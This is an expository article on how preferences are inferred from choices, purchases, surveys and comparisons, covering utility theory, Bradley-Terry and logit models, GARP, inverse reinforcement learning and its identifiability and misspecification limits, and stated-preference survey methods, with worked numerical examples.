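# Learning human preferences from data: how choices, votes and feedback are turned into preferences, and what is distorted on the way

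## What it means to measure a preference

Preference learning means inferring what people want from evidence such as purchases, survey answers, ballots, clicks and judgments about which of two AI outputs is better. Economists, election officials, online platforms and AI developers all do it. They can observe behaviour but not preferences, so they have to make assumptions to infer the preferences. Combining many people's preferences so that a government or a company can act on them takes further assumptions.

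### Orderings and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. If Ana prefers the train to the bus, that is a fact about Ana, and she could still dispute the claim that the train is better. To form a preference ordering, which ranks the options from better to worse by her own judgment, Ana's comparisons must be complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

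Actual people fail on both counts. Someone may be unable to say whether the death of one friend would be worse than the death of two acquaintances. Transitivity would fail for a coffee drinker offered a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

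The best-known argument that people's preferences *should* be transitive is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to trade it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument works only if there is always some sum she would pay for the next swap, whatever she has already lost. It also doesn't establish whether real people's preferences are transitive. Most methods assume that they are, because otherwise there is no consistent ranking to recover.

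Utility is a number assigned to each option, higher for the options a person likes better. When only the order of the numbers counts, the utility is ordinal, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 for train, bus and walking mean the same as 100, 2 and 1. When the size of the differences also counts, the utility is cardinal. The two sets of scores then describe different preferences, because in the second the train is far ahead and the gap between bus and walking is tiny by comparison.

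A ranking cannot show those differences, but choices between gambles can, using a method John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. In Ana's case, the train counts as 1 and walking as 0. She chooses between the bus for certain and a lottery that gives her the train with some probability and otherwise leaves her to walk. If she is indifferent when the chance of the train is 80%, the bus counts as 0.8. The method assumes that she weighs outcomes by their probabilities, and its zero and unit are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected that such numbers only express people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Harsanyi (2008) reports this objection and disagrees with it.

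### Comparing one person with another

The arbitrary unit starts to matter when we compare two people. Harsanyi imagines that he has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. He has to compare utility *differences*, meaning how much each friend would gain. To decide which friend is worse off to begin with, he would have to compare utility *levels*. Utilitarians need to compare differences because they add up everyone's utility. Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members requires comparing levels, at least when it is stated in terms of utility.

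Choices alone supply neither. Suppose Ana gains 0.2 from having the train instead of the bus, and Ben gains 0.5 from having the bus instead. Total utility is higher with the bus. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by ten, her gain becomes 2 and total utility is higher with the train, yet the new numbers fit all her choices as well as the old ones did. Lionel Robbins concluded in 1932 that there is no way to compare two people's satisfactions, and that became the orthodox view in economics.

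*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) argues that it is possible to compare different people's utilities even though the evidence doesn't settle the comparisons. List draws an analogy with translation. Rival ways of translating a language may fit everything its speakers do, but people can still translate because long-standing conventions settle which one to use. Similarly, one can posit a fixed link between utility and something observable. Harsanyi argues that people will often misjudge each other's utilities, especially across cultures, but that these mistaken judgments are still meaningful.

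One convention that List discusses sets each person's best option at 1 and worst option at 0, so somebody who barely cares about the outcome counts as much as somebody whose livelihood depends on it. Any method that adds people's preferences together gives each person some weight, whether or not its designers chose the weights deliberately. Elections give every voter the same weight, for example, while markets give more weight to people who spend more money.

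### Four steps from evidence to action

Every method for learning preferences has the same four steps: elicit evidence, infer preferences from it, aggregate the preferences of different people, and act on the result. For example, a town council might want to know whether residents would rather have a new park or a new library.

Elicitation is the procedure for collecting evidence from people, in this case a questionnaire. Its wording can influence the answers, residents who reply can differ from those who don't, and some who reply may answer tactically.

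The next step is inference, in which the council's staff read a tick beside "park" as a preference for the park. This inference can be wrong even when the tick accurately records a resident's choice, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A resident who would prefer a library with a children's section may have ticked "park" because she wrongly believed the library wouldn't have one.

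At the aggregation step, the staff count the ticks. If 60 residents mildly favour the park and 40 badly need the library, the park wins, even though no one lied or miscounted. Finally, the council builds a park, which may differ from the one people had in mind. This last error grows when someone optimizes strongly for the measured preferences. For example, a developer who trains an AI model to score well on estimated preferences can end up with outputs quite unlike any that people compared.

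An error in an early step carries over into later ones. More replies will reduce the random error in the council's count, but not the bias from a loaded question.

### What noise reveals

Ask a person the same question twice and the answers sometimes differ. A random utility model takes this into account by adding a random amount to the utility of each option every time a choice comes up, and assuming that the person picks the highest total. If the random amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility, as the lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* set out. With two options, x and y, this gives the Bradley-Terry model:

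P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here u(x) and u(y) are the utilities, and β is the choice sharpness, or how reliably the person picks the option with the higher utility. With β = 1 and a utility gap of 1, the probability of choosing x is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 0.73. With a gap of 0.1, it is about 0.52, barely above chance. As β grows, the probability approaches 1 for any positive gap.

The mistakes let an observer measure the size of the gap as well as the order. A person who never made mistakes would choose x every time in both cases, and the observer would learn only the order. Because she does make them, the observer can solve the formula for the gap, which equals ln(p/(1 − p))/β, where p is the share of choices that go to x. This gives a cardinal quantity from purely ordinal answers. The same formula is the usual basis for reward models, the networks that AI developers train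 to predict how much people will like an output.

Small gaps take a lot of data to detect. It takes about 19 independent choices to put the observed share two standard errors away from an even split when the gap is 1, and about 1,600 when the gap is 0.1.

Choices reveal intensity only as the product of β and the gap, so a decisive person with mild preferences and an erratic person with strong ones can produce identical data. Noise therefore does not solve the problem of comparing Ana with Ben. A 73% share could also arise without noise, if 73 people in 100 always choose x and the other 27 always choose y. Telling these two explanations apart requires repeated answers from the same people.

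Applying the model to more than two options requires the further assumption that the odds between any two of them stay the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose a commuter takes the car and a red bus equally often, and a blue bus is added that is identical to the red one except for its paint. The model now gives each option a third, so the car's share drops from a half to a third, even though the commuter has no new reason to drive less.

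### How much one answer can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits. A comparison of two options, with no ties, therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a vote for one of four candidates carries at most 2. That vote doesn't show which of the six possible orders the voter would put the other three candidates in. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a full ranking of them carries up to about 21.8 bits, and it would take at least 22 comparisons to recover that ranking even if every answer were perfect.

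These figures measure capacity, the most information a response can carry. Someone who ranks ten options at random uses the full 21.8 bits but reveals nothing about what she likes. A slider from 0 to 100 can carry 6.7 bits, whether or not anyone can tell a 63 from a 64.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison can yield far less useful information than the maximum of one bit. Suppose an analyst knows that the gap between x and y is 1, with β = 1, but has no idea which option is ahead. One comparison points to the right option 73% of the time and yields about 0.16 bits of information about which is ahead. With a gap of 0.1, it yields about 0.002 bits. These figures assume that errors don't systematically favour either option. If y is ahead but the question's wording leads most people to choose x, more answers make the analyst surer of the wrong conclusion.

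In everyday usage, distortion is any systematic gap between the preferences people hold and the ones a method records. Voting theorists use a narrower measure, the distortion ratio, which is the worst-case value of the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the option the method picks. If the best option would give people 0.6 on average and the winner gives them 0.2, the ratio in that case is 3. A method that always found the best option would have a ratio of 1. Either kind of distortion can occur without the other. An honest election with a flawless count can have a high distortion ratio because the ballots don't record how strongly voters feel. A leading survey question distorts in the everyday sense, but an analysis that assumes the answers are truthful won't detect it. Calculating the ratio also requires averaging utilities across people, which assumes that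 the comparison Robbins ruled out is possible.

### Whether the preference is there before the question

All of this assumes that there is something to measure. Some economists avoid the issue by treating preferences as just patterns of choice, so that a person cannot choose against her preference. But people have preferences that no choice could express, such as a preference for winning a particular lottery prize. Most of the debate is about what preferences, if any, people hold before anyone asks them.

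In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic argues that asking people what they prefer helps create the preference. He illustrates this with a joke, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic contrasts measuring preferences with measuring weight. A pan balance and a sliding scale put two objects in the same order, but people often rank two options one way when they choose between them and the opposite way when they price them, so no single ordering can explain both answers. His claim is about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, houses and surgical treatments, and does not cover every everyday choice.

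The economist Charles Plott defended the older picture in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. Under his discovered preference hypothesis, people have coherent preferences but may need practice and incentives to find them, so early inconsistency fades. An online experiment in *Preference Discovery* found evidence that people do learn their tastes as predicted, though with more error than the theory suggested. The evidence that preferences become coherent is weaker. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls that he and his colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis around the turn of the century. They found that violations of standard decision theory often persisted when people repeated the tasks for real money, sometimes in markets. According to Slovic, other experimenters did finally get choices and prices to agree, in markets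 with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That result is weak support for Plott's hypothesis, since penalties may teach people to be consistent without uncovering preferences they already had.

Kahneman took a position between the two in emails that Sugden published. He held that answers depend on context, but that people often have a view about which context brings out their real wishes, such as being calm and having time to reflect. In an informal test he described, people said whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one, and then whether they would buy it after losing the same sum in cash. Many switched from no to yes. When the questions came in the reverse order, people stayed with yes, which Kahneman took as a sign that they endorsed the answer to the cash question. Another pair of questions described the same outcomes as lives saved or as lives lost,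 and people who saw that they had contradicted themselves were simply dumbfounded. Sugden doubts that there is a "true self" to consult.

What makes a method faithful depends on which of these views is right, and that probably varies with the option. People plausibly have a stable ordering of options for a daily commute, and a faithful method recovers it. If Plott is right about less familiar options, the standard is what people would choose after practice, and a method can fail simply because it is used too early. Someone who has never thought about the money value of a wetland may have no preference for the recorded answer to match. Researchers can still check whether equivalent questions get the same answer, and whether people stand by it after seeing the other wording. Successful prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a survey that frames a choice the way a shop does can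 forecast sales very well without showing what the same people would want if the choice were described differently.

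## Inferring preferences from observed choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers using only their purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Economists call this revealed preference. A purchase costs the buyer money, unlike a hypothetical answer in a survey. But the inference assumes that she knew about the other basket and bought what she wanted, and a record of the purchase doesn't show whether either is true.

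### When purchases contradict each other

Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears for 10. A week later apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears, again for 10. In the first week she could have bought the second basket for 8 and kept the other 2, so she must prefer the first basket. In the second week she could have bought the first basket for 8, so by the same reasoning she must prefer the second, and no single preference ordering is consistent with both choices.

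Contradictions can also involve a longer chain of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of any length. It requires that if a chain of choices leads from A down to B, then A must have cost at least as much as B when the shopper bought B.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that passing this test is enough. Some continuous utility function that rises with the quantity of each good can explain a finite set of purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP. His proof works by looking for the utilities directly. Give each purchased basket i a utility u_i and a positive number m_i, which stands for the value of a little more money to the shopper at that moment. For every pair of baskets, the numbers have to satisfy

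u_i − u_j ≤ m_j × (cost of basket i − cost of basket j, both at the prices when she bought j)

Replacing basket j with basket i cannot raise her utility by more than the extra money is worth to her. For the fruit, the inequalities are u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2m₂ and u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2m₁. Each basket would need a lower utility than the other, so no such numbers exist. When the purchases contain no contradiction, the numbers exist, and an economist can build a utility function from them.

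Usually many utility functions fit the same choices, and they can give different rankings of baskets the shopper never bought. The consistency test can also be too easy to pass. If prices stay fixed while her income grows, each budget includes everything in the one before, so her choices cannot contradict each other.

Since GARP is pass or fail, Afriat added a measure of how badly a shopper fails, the critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, we shrink all her budgets by the same proportion when working out what else she could have bought. The index is the largest fraction of the original budgets that leaves no contradiction, so a consistent shopper scores 1. In the fruit example, the budgets of 10 have to shrink to 8 before the alternative basket is no longer cheaper than the budget, so the index is 0.8.

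### How consistent people are

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), the best-known large test, gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets each. In each round, participants divided points between two accounts at a given exchange rate, knowing the computer would pay out only one of them, each with a 50% chance. The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions in their choices. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier 50-round laboratory version. Among the Dutch participants, younger, richer and better-educated people scored higher, and men scored higher than women. The largest of these gaps, between young and old, was 5.1 percentage points.

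In the journal version, published the next year, Choi and colleagues reported that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. The association remained after they controlled for income, education and other differences between households. They took this as evidence that the index measures a general ability to make good decisions.

However, a high score does not guarantee sensible choices. Someone who puts every point in the same account scores a perfect 1, even though in many rounds the other account offers more money with the same probability. To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added to each person's data a copy with the two accounts swapped. The average score fell to 0.733.

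The evidence is weaker for the claim about general ability. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared the supermarket records of 1,055 shoppers in southern China with the same people's choices in an experiment like the Dutch one. Average consistency scores were almost identical, at 0.946 for two years of meat and vegetable purchases and 0.941 for the experiment, but the two scores were uncorrelated across shoppers. Scores for different tasks within an experiment did correlate, at between 0.25 and 0.41. The wealth result may therefore reflect a narrower skill with money and risk.

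Chen and colleagues also shuffled each person's spending shares between budgets and recalculated the index. In the experiment, 77% of people were significantly more consistent than their shuffled choices, compared with only 23% in the supermarket. A shopper who always spends about the same share of her budget on meat gets a high score whether she weighs up each purchase or buys out of habit. A low score doesn't prove that she made mistakes, either. If she wants stews in winter and salads in summer, her purchases can violate GARP even though each one was right for her at the time.

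### From choice shares to weights

Many decisions are between a few distinct options, such as taking the train or the bus. Economists analyse them with discrete choice models, which estimate how much each attribute of an option counts. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to a fixed weight. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden tied those weights to measurable attributes such as price and travel time, work for which he later won a Nobel prize. The utility of option i is a weighted sum of its attributes, V_i, plus a random term, and with the Gumbel noise of the last section the choice probabilities are

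P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j)

Suppose the train is 20 minutes faster than the bus, and 60% of commuters take it when it costs €2 more than the bus, but only 45% when it costs €4 more. The natural logarithm of the odds gives the utility gap, which is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 at €2 and ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20 at €4. The extra €2 lowers the train's utility by 0.61, or about 0.30 per euro. The train is still ahead by 0.41 after the first €2 has lowered its utility by 0.61, so the 20 minutes must be worth 0.41 + 0.61 = 1.02. Dividing 1.02 by 0.30 gives a willingness to pay of about €3.30 for the 20 minutes, or €10 an hour. With more attributes and thousands of trips, software searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

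Dividing the weight on time by the weight on money also cancels out the choice sharpness β, which multiplies both equally. A commuter who chooses erratically and one who chooses consistently therefore get the same estimate if both would pay €10 to save an hour.

Leaving out an attribute causes a systematic error. If more expensive trains are also more comfortable and the data do not include comfort, high fares deter fewer people than they would if all trains were equally comfortable. The model then underestimates how much commuters care about money and overestimates what they would pay for the other attributes. Data in which fares change for reasons unrelated to comfort will help, but more data from the same trains will not.

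The €10 is also an average, and it may not be right for any individual commuter. Half of them might pay €20 an hour and the other half nothing. A mixed logit model allows for such differences by letting the weights vary from person to person.

### When a new option changes the choice

Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. This property causes the problem with the red and blue buses in the last section. The formula treats the random parts of the two buses' utilities as unrelated, although anything that puts a commuter off one bus will put her off the other.

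Nested logit models correct this by grouping similar options. If the car and both buses are equally attractive, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^μ), where μ measures how independent the two buses' random terms are. At μ = 1 the car gets a third, as before. At μ = 0.5 it gets 41%, and as μ approaches 0 its share approaches the half that common sense suggests. Analysts can estimate μ from choice data, but they have to decide which options belong together, which is easy for buses and harder for options such as political candidates.

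The decoy effect is a deeper problem. A shopper is choosing between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. The shop adds a third camera that costs as much as the expensive one but takes worse pictures. Hardly anyone buys the third camera, but the share of people who buy the better one goes up. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed this pattern in experiments in 1982.

Adding a third camera to a shelf of two can increase sales of one of the original two. Random utility models can't explain this decoy effect, however they group the options. In these models, a camera that comes top among three would also have come top among two of them, so a new option can take buyers away from the old ones but never add any. One possible explanation is that a camera's utility depends on the other cameras on the shelf. The observer then has to decide which shelf shows what the shopper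 really wants. Another is that the shopper has one stable preference and makes a mistake either when the decoy is present or when it is absent. Both explanations fit the same sales figures, so those figures alone can't be used to tell which is correct.

### Recovering a reward from a series of actions

Some preferences show only in a series of actions. A driver who turns away from her destination may be heading for a faster road, so an observer can learn little about what she likes from a single turn. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers preferences from sequences of actions. It represents them as a reward function, which gives each step a number, and assumes that the person is trying to collect a high total. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, so later rewards count for less. The observed behaviour is a policy,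 a rule that determines what the person does in each situation.

Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the observed policy beats all the alternatives by the widest margin. Maximum entropy methods, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed in 2008, have largely replaced that approach. They assume that a driver takes each possible route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The algorithm starts with guessed weights for motorways, scenery and other features, and calculates how likely she would be to take each route with those weights. If the predicted routes include more motorway on average than her real trips, it lowers the weight on motorways. It repeats this until the averages match for every feature.

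Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that this is the discrete choice formula again. It has the same weakness, because two routes that differ by one side street count as separate options, like the red and blue buses. Economists usually account for randomness by assuming that the person chooses the best action given things the observer cannot see, while machine-learning researchers often build randomness into the objective itself.

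Researchers in economics and inverse reinforcement learning estimate preferences, rather than just imitating recorded behaviour, because preferences can help predict what people would do in new conditions. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data show little about how Danes would respond to a low tax. Economists estimated what Danish buyers want from a car and then simulated other tax rates. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

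Even if people never make mistakes, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour, which is one reason Ng and Russell needed their margin rule. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. So does potential shaping, a less obvious change that assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, the driver could receive a bonus for reaching the motorway and lose it when she leaves. Over a whole trip, the additions cancel except for a constant that depends on where she started, so they don't change which route is best.

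These ambiguities are harmless as long as nothing else changes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by a positive multiple, by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected value. Under the maximum entropy assumption, perfect data can leave only these differences unresolved. If the driver always takes the best route, her choices provide less information, because two rewards can produce the same best route but different second-best routes. Her mistakes are informative here too, provided they follow the assumed formula.

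### Separating wants from mistakes

Ben's alarm rings at six every weekday, but he sleeps until eight. He may want to sleep and be good at getting what he wants. He may want to get up but be so bad at pursuing this that he always does the opposite. Or he may not care when he gets up, and stay in bed out of habit. An assistant that decides whether to drag him out of bed needs to know which explanation is right, but it can't tell from his behavior alone, which is consistent with all three.

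Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that converts the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that policy regardless of the reward.

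They then construct three pairs that fit any observed policy:

- A rational planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else.
- An anti-rational planner that always takes the action with the lowest reward, with the signs of all those rewards reversed.
- An indifferent planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere.

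An observer cannot choose between them by collecting more data. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguities above, some of which an observer can resolve by watching the same rational person in different environments. The potential loss is also large. Whatever an assistant does on Ben's behalf, some reward that fits his behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

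Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. To see whether that helps here, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward generates the behaviour, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few lines of code can turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three pairs above, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible account of Ben from its exact opposite, because reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward leaves his behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer.

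The true account is probably more complex than the three artificial ones, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. Measured complexity also depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true account could be the shortest. The pair's result about opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture and is enough to make the inference fail. An assistant that cannot tell a reward from its negative might give people what they least want.

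People nonetheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building a few of them into the algorithm. An obvious candidate is that evolution made people roughly competent at getting what they want, given limited time and memory. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this treats human goals as if they were evolution's goals. The objection is weaker against the more modest claim that people are not systematically anti-rational. That claim would be enough to rule out the reversed pair, but not to settle whether Ben wants to get up.

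### Modelling the mistakes

The maximum entropy formula assumes that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rare. Ben oversleeps every day, so the formula counts each morning as further evidence that he likes staying in bed, even if the cause is a systematic weakness.

Owain Evans and colleagues therefore estimated people's preferences together with specific biases. One was hyperbolic discounting, in which people give immediate rewards so much weight that they abandon their own plans. A model that includes this bias can predict both that Ben sets his alarm and that he turns it off. In the evening he prefers to get up early, but when the alarm rings, he gives more weight to the immediate reward of staying in bed. To conclude that Ben *really* wants to get up, however, an observer must also decide that his evening preference counts and his morning one does not. This is the same normative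 assumption that Kahneman and Sugden disagreed about.

Recent work also models limits on memory and attention. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats apparently irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory and infers what the person remembered along with the other unknowns. It assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works, and its memory model is, according to the paper, probably too simple for realistic people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models drivers who do not notice everything on the road. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that drivers notice everything, but may still find a reward that fits their behaviour. In the paper's simulated driving task, the ordinary method could add a bonus for driving over ice, so an observer using it could mistake a driver who overlooked the ice for one who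 enjoys driving over it.

Sometimes the observer lacks information that the decision-maker had. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) write that medical records may omit things the doctor could see, so that near-optimal treatment looks like an error and the learned reward is misleading. They calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing data are a plausible explanation for the apparent errors, but the calculation cannot show that the doctor saw what the record lacks.

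People also improve with practice, but most methods assume a fixed policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the reward of someone who is still learning what works, under weaker assumptions than noisy rationality. The method suits the preferences Plott described, which people discover by trying things, but is less useful for Ben, who has had years of practice.

### How a slightly wrong assumption corrupts the reward

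None of these models of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small inaccuracy affects the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person's behaviour can differ from the standard models before the inferred reward is faulty. Their later paper also measures how faulty the reward is, on a scale from 0, where it ranks all policies correctly, to 1, the maximum error.

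Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error in the inferred reward can exceed 0.5, which they describe as very large. Potential shaping explains why. If the true discount factor is γ₁, adding γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't change behaviour. If the factor is γ₂, the same addition leaves a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), which does. Even with factors as close as 0.990 and 0.991, the remainder can be large because nothing limits the size of Φ. If Φ is 1,000,000 in some situation, the remainder there is 1,000 in absolute value, which can outweigh everything the person cares about. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so no observer can expect to get the factor exactly right. A tiny error about how actions lead to outcomes has an equally bad worst case.

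Small errors in the behavioural data can also cause large errors in the inferred preferences. For the maximum entropy model, and any other in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can push the error almost to 1. Someone who picks x over y 50.1% of the time slightly prefers x, but a record that shows 49.9% reverses the order. The error scale doesn't measure how strongly she feels, so the mistake may do her little harm, unless she cares a great deal and chooses erratically.

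A wrong value for choice sharpness (β), by contrast, does not change the ranking of the policies. If the observer assumes β is 2 when it is 1, every inferred reward is half its proper size. The ranking is unaffected only for one person at a time, because adding up the inferred rewards of two people with different β would give the more decisive one too much weight.

These are all worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. They suggest that ruling some out in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is not among them. A commuter model with weights only on fare and travel time cannot include an enormous Φ, and the discount factor does not matter for a single choice with immediate results. The results are most worrying for flexible rewards and long sequences of actions. Even a simple model can fail badly if it is wrong about which options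 the person had, and Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues in which that error was in some cases catastrophic. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is unrealistic to expect to eliminate such errors outside very narrow domains, and a better algorithm built on the same behavioural model will not remove them.

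### Adding other evidence

An observer can change the situation and see how behaviour responds, instead of refining the assumptions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies AI systems that adapt to a user by watching what she does. If her bias is a fixed distortion between what she wants and how she acts, the paper proves that no amount of watching can distinguish her from an unbiased user in different circumstances. If the bias depends on her beliefs, as confirmation bias does, the system can identify it by temporarily removing the rewards, because her actions should then reflect only the bias. These interventions can fail for a fixed distortion, and the paper tests them only in simulations.

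*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks for more demonstrations about features the person may have neglected at first. The algorithm attributes changes in her behaviour between the first and later demonstrations to changes in her attention, because it assumes that what she wants stays the same. The researchers set the levels of attention using simulated human feedback. The algorithm's inferences would be misleading if the robot's question changed what she wanted, which is a real possibility if people construct preferences when asked.

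A similar assumption lets economists combine choices with the prices people name. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats both as noisy measures of one underlying preference, each with its own pattern of error. So when people choose one option but put a higher price on the other, as Slovic found, they may still have only one preference ordering. To find out, a researcher has to work out whether noise alone could produce the reversals, which depends on the pattern of the errors.

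Surveys can also help to explain why people chose as they did. Suppose that people who live near a station take the train more often. The short walk may encourage them, or people who like trains may have moved there. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) uses surveys that ask people how likely they would be to make a choice in various hypothetical situations. The method assumes that two people who give the same answers have the same hidden tastes, so it attributes any difference in their actual travel to where they live. The answers can be inaccurate forecasts, for example because people exaggerate how often they would take the train, as long as the same tastes drive their answers and their choices. When the survey and the travel data come from different people, the method gives only a range for the effect of living near a station.

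## Asking people directly

Researchers have to ask people what they would pay for things that have no purchase records, such as a railway line that doesn't exist yet or a wetland that nobody sells. Economists call the answers stated preferences. Asking lets researchers describe any option and change one feature at a time, but a wrong answer usually has no consequences for the respondent, and different ways of asking can produce different preferences.

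### What each format yields

Suppose a town council wants to know what a new park is worth to residents. The simplest method is an open question, such as "What is the most you would pay for the park each year?" A reply of €30 directly states a willingness to pay, so the council needs no model to interpret it. But the council has to assume that people can put a number on a park. They rarely do this in shops, where they see a price and only decide whether to accept it. Some residents write zero because they object to a special tax, even though they want the park. Others may answer tactically, giving a low figure if they expect the council to charge them what they say, or a high one if they expect somebody else to pay.

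The council could instead name a price and ask for a yes or a no, as in a referendum. Each resident sees one randomly chosen price. Suppose 80% would vote for the park at €10 a year, 50% at €20 and 20% at €40. The median resident would then pay at most about €20. Since 30% of residents would pay at least €10 but not €20, another 30% at least €20 but not €40, and 20% at least €40, the average is at least 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = €17. The true average could be much higher, because the answers don't show how much more than €40 the last group would pay.

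A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so this format needs more respondents than an open question, but it gives them little reason to lie. If a resident values the park at more than €20, she gains nothing by opposing it at €20, as long as she believes that her answer could affect the decision and that she would really have to pay.

A designed choice experiment, which marketing researchers call conjoint analysis, also measures what the parts of an option are worth to people. For example, respondents choose repeatedly between phones that differ in brand, shape, size, memory and price. The researcher estimates a weight for each feature using the discrete choice formula from the last section. Unlike someone studying purchases, she decides which features go together, so she can offer an expensive train with hard seats to separate the effect of the fare from that of comfort.

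Two brands, three shapes, three sizes and four amounts of memory make 72 possible phones, even before prices vary, so researchers show people only a subset. The smallest subsets work only if the values of the features add up. If extra memory is worth more on a large phone than on a small one, the weights will be wrong and researchers can't detect the error from the data. To find the willingness to pay for a whole phone, researchers also have to offer the option of buying nothing. Suppose a phone's features have a total utility of 2.4, each €100 of price subtracts 0.6, and buying nothing has a utility of 0.6. The phone then has a higher utility than buying nothing at any price below €300.

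Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere invented in 1987, suits lists of items without prices or features, such as policy goals. Suppose a respondent sees four goals and picks A as the most important and D as the least. The researcher then knows that A beats the other three and that B and C beat D, which settles five of the six possible comparisons, all but B against C. The two picks give up to 3.6 bits of information, compared with up to 2 for a single favourite. Researchers usually assume that people pick the worst item by the same standard as the best, but there is some evidence that they don't always.

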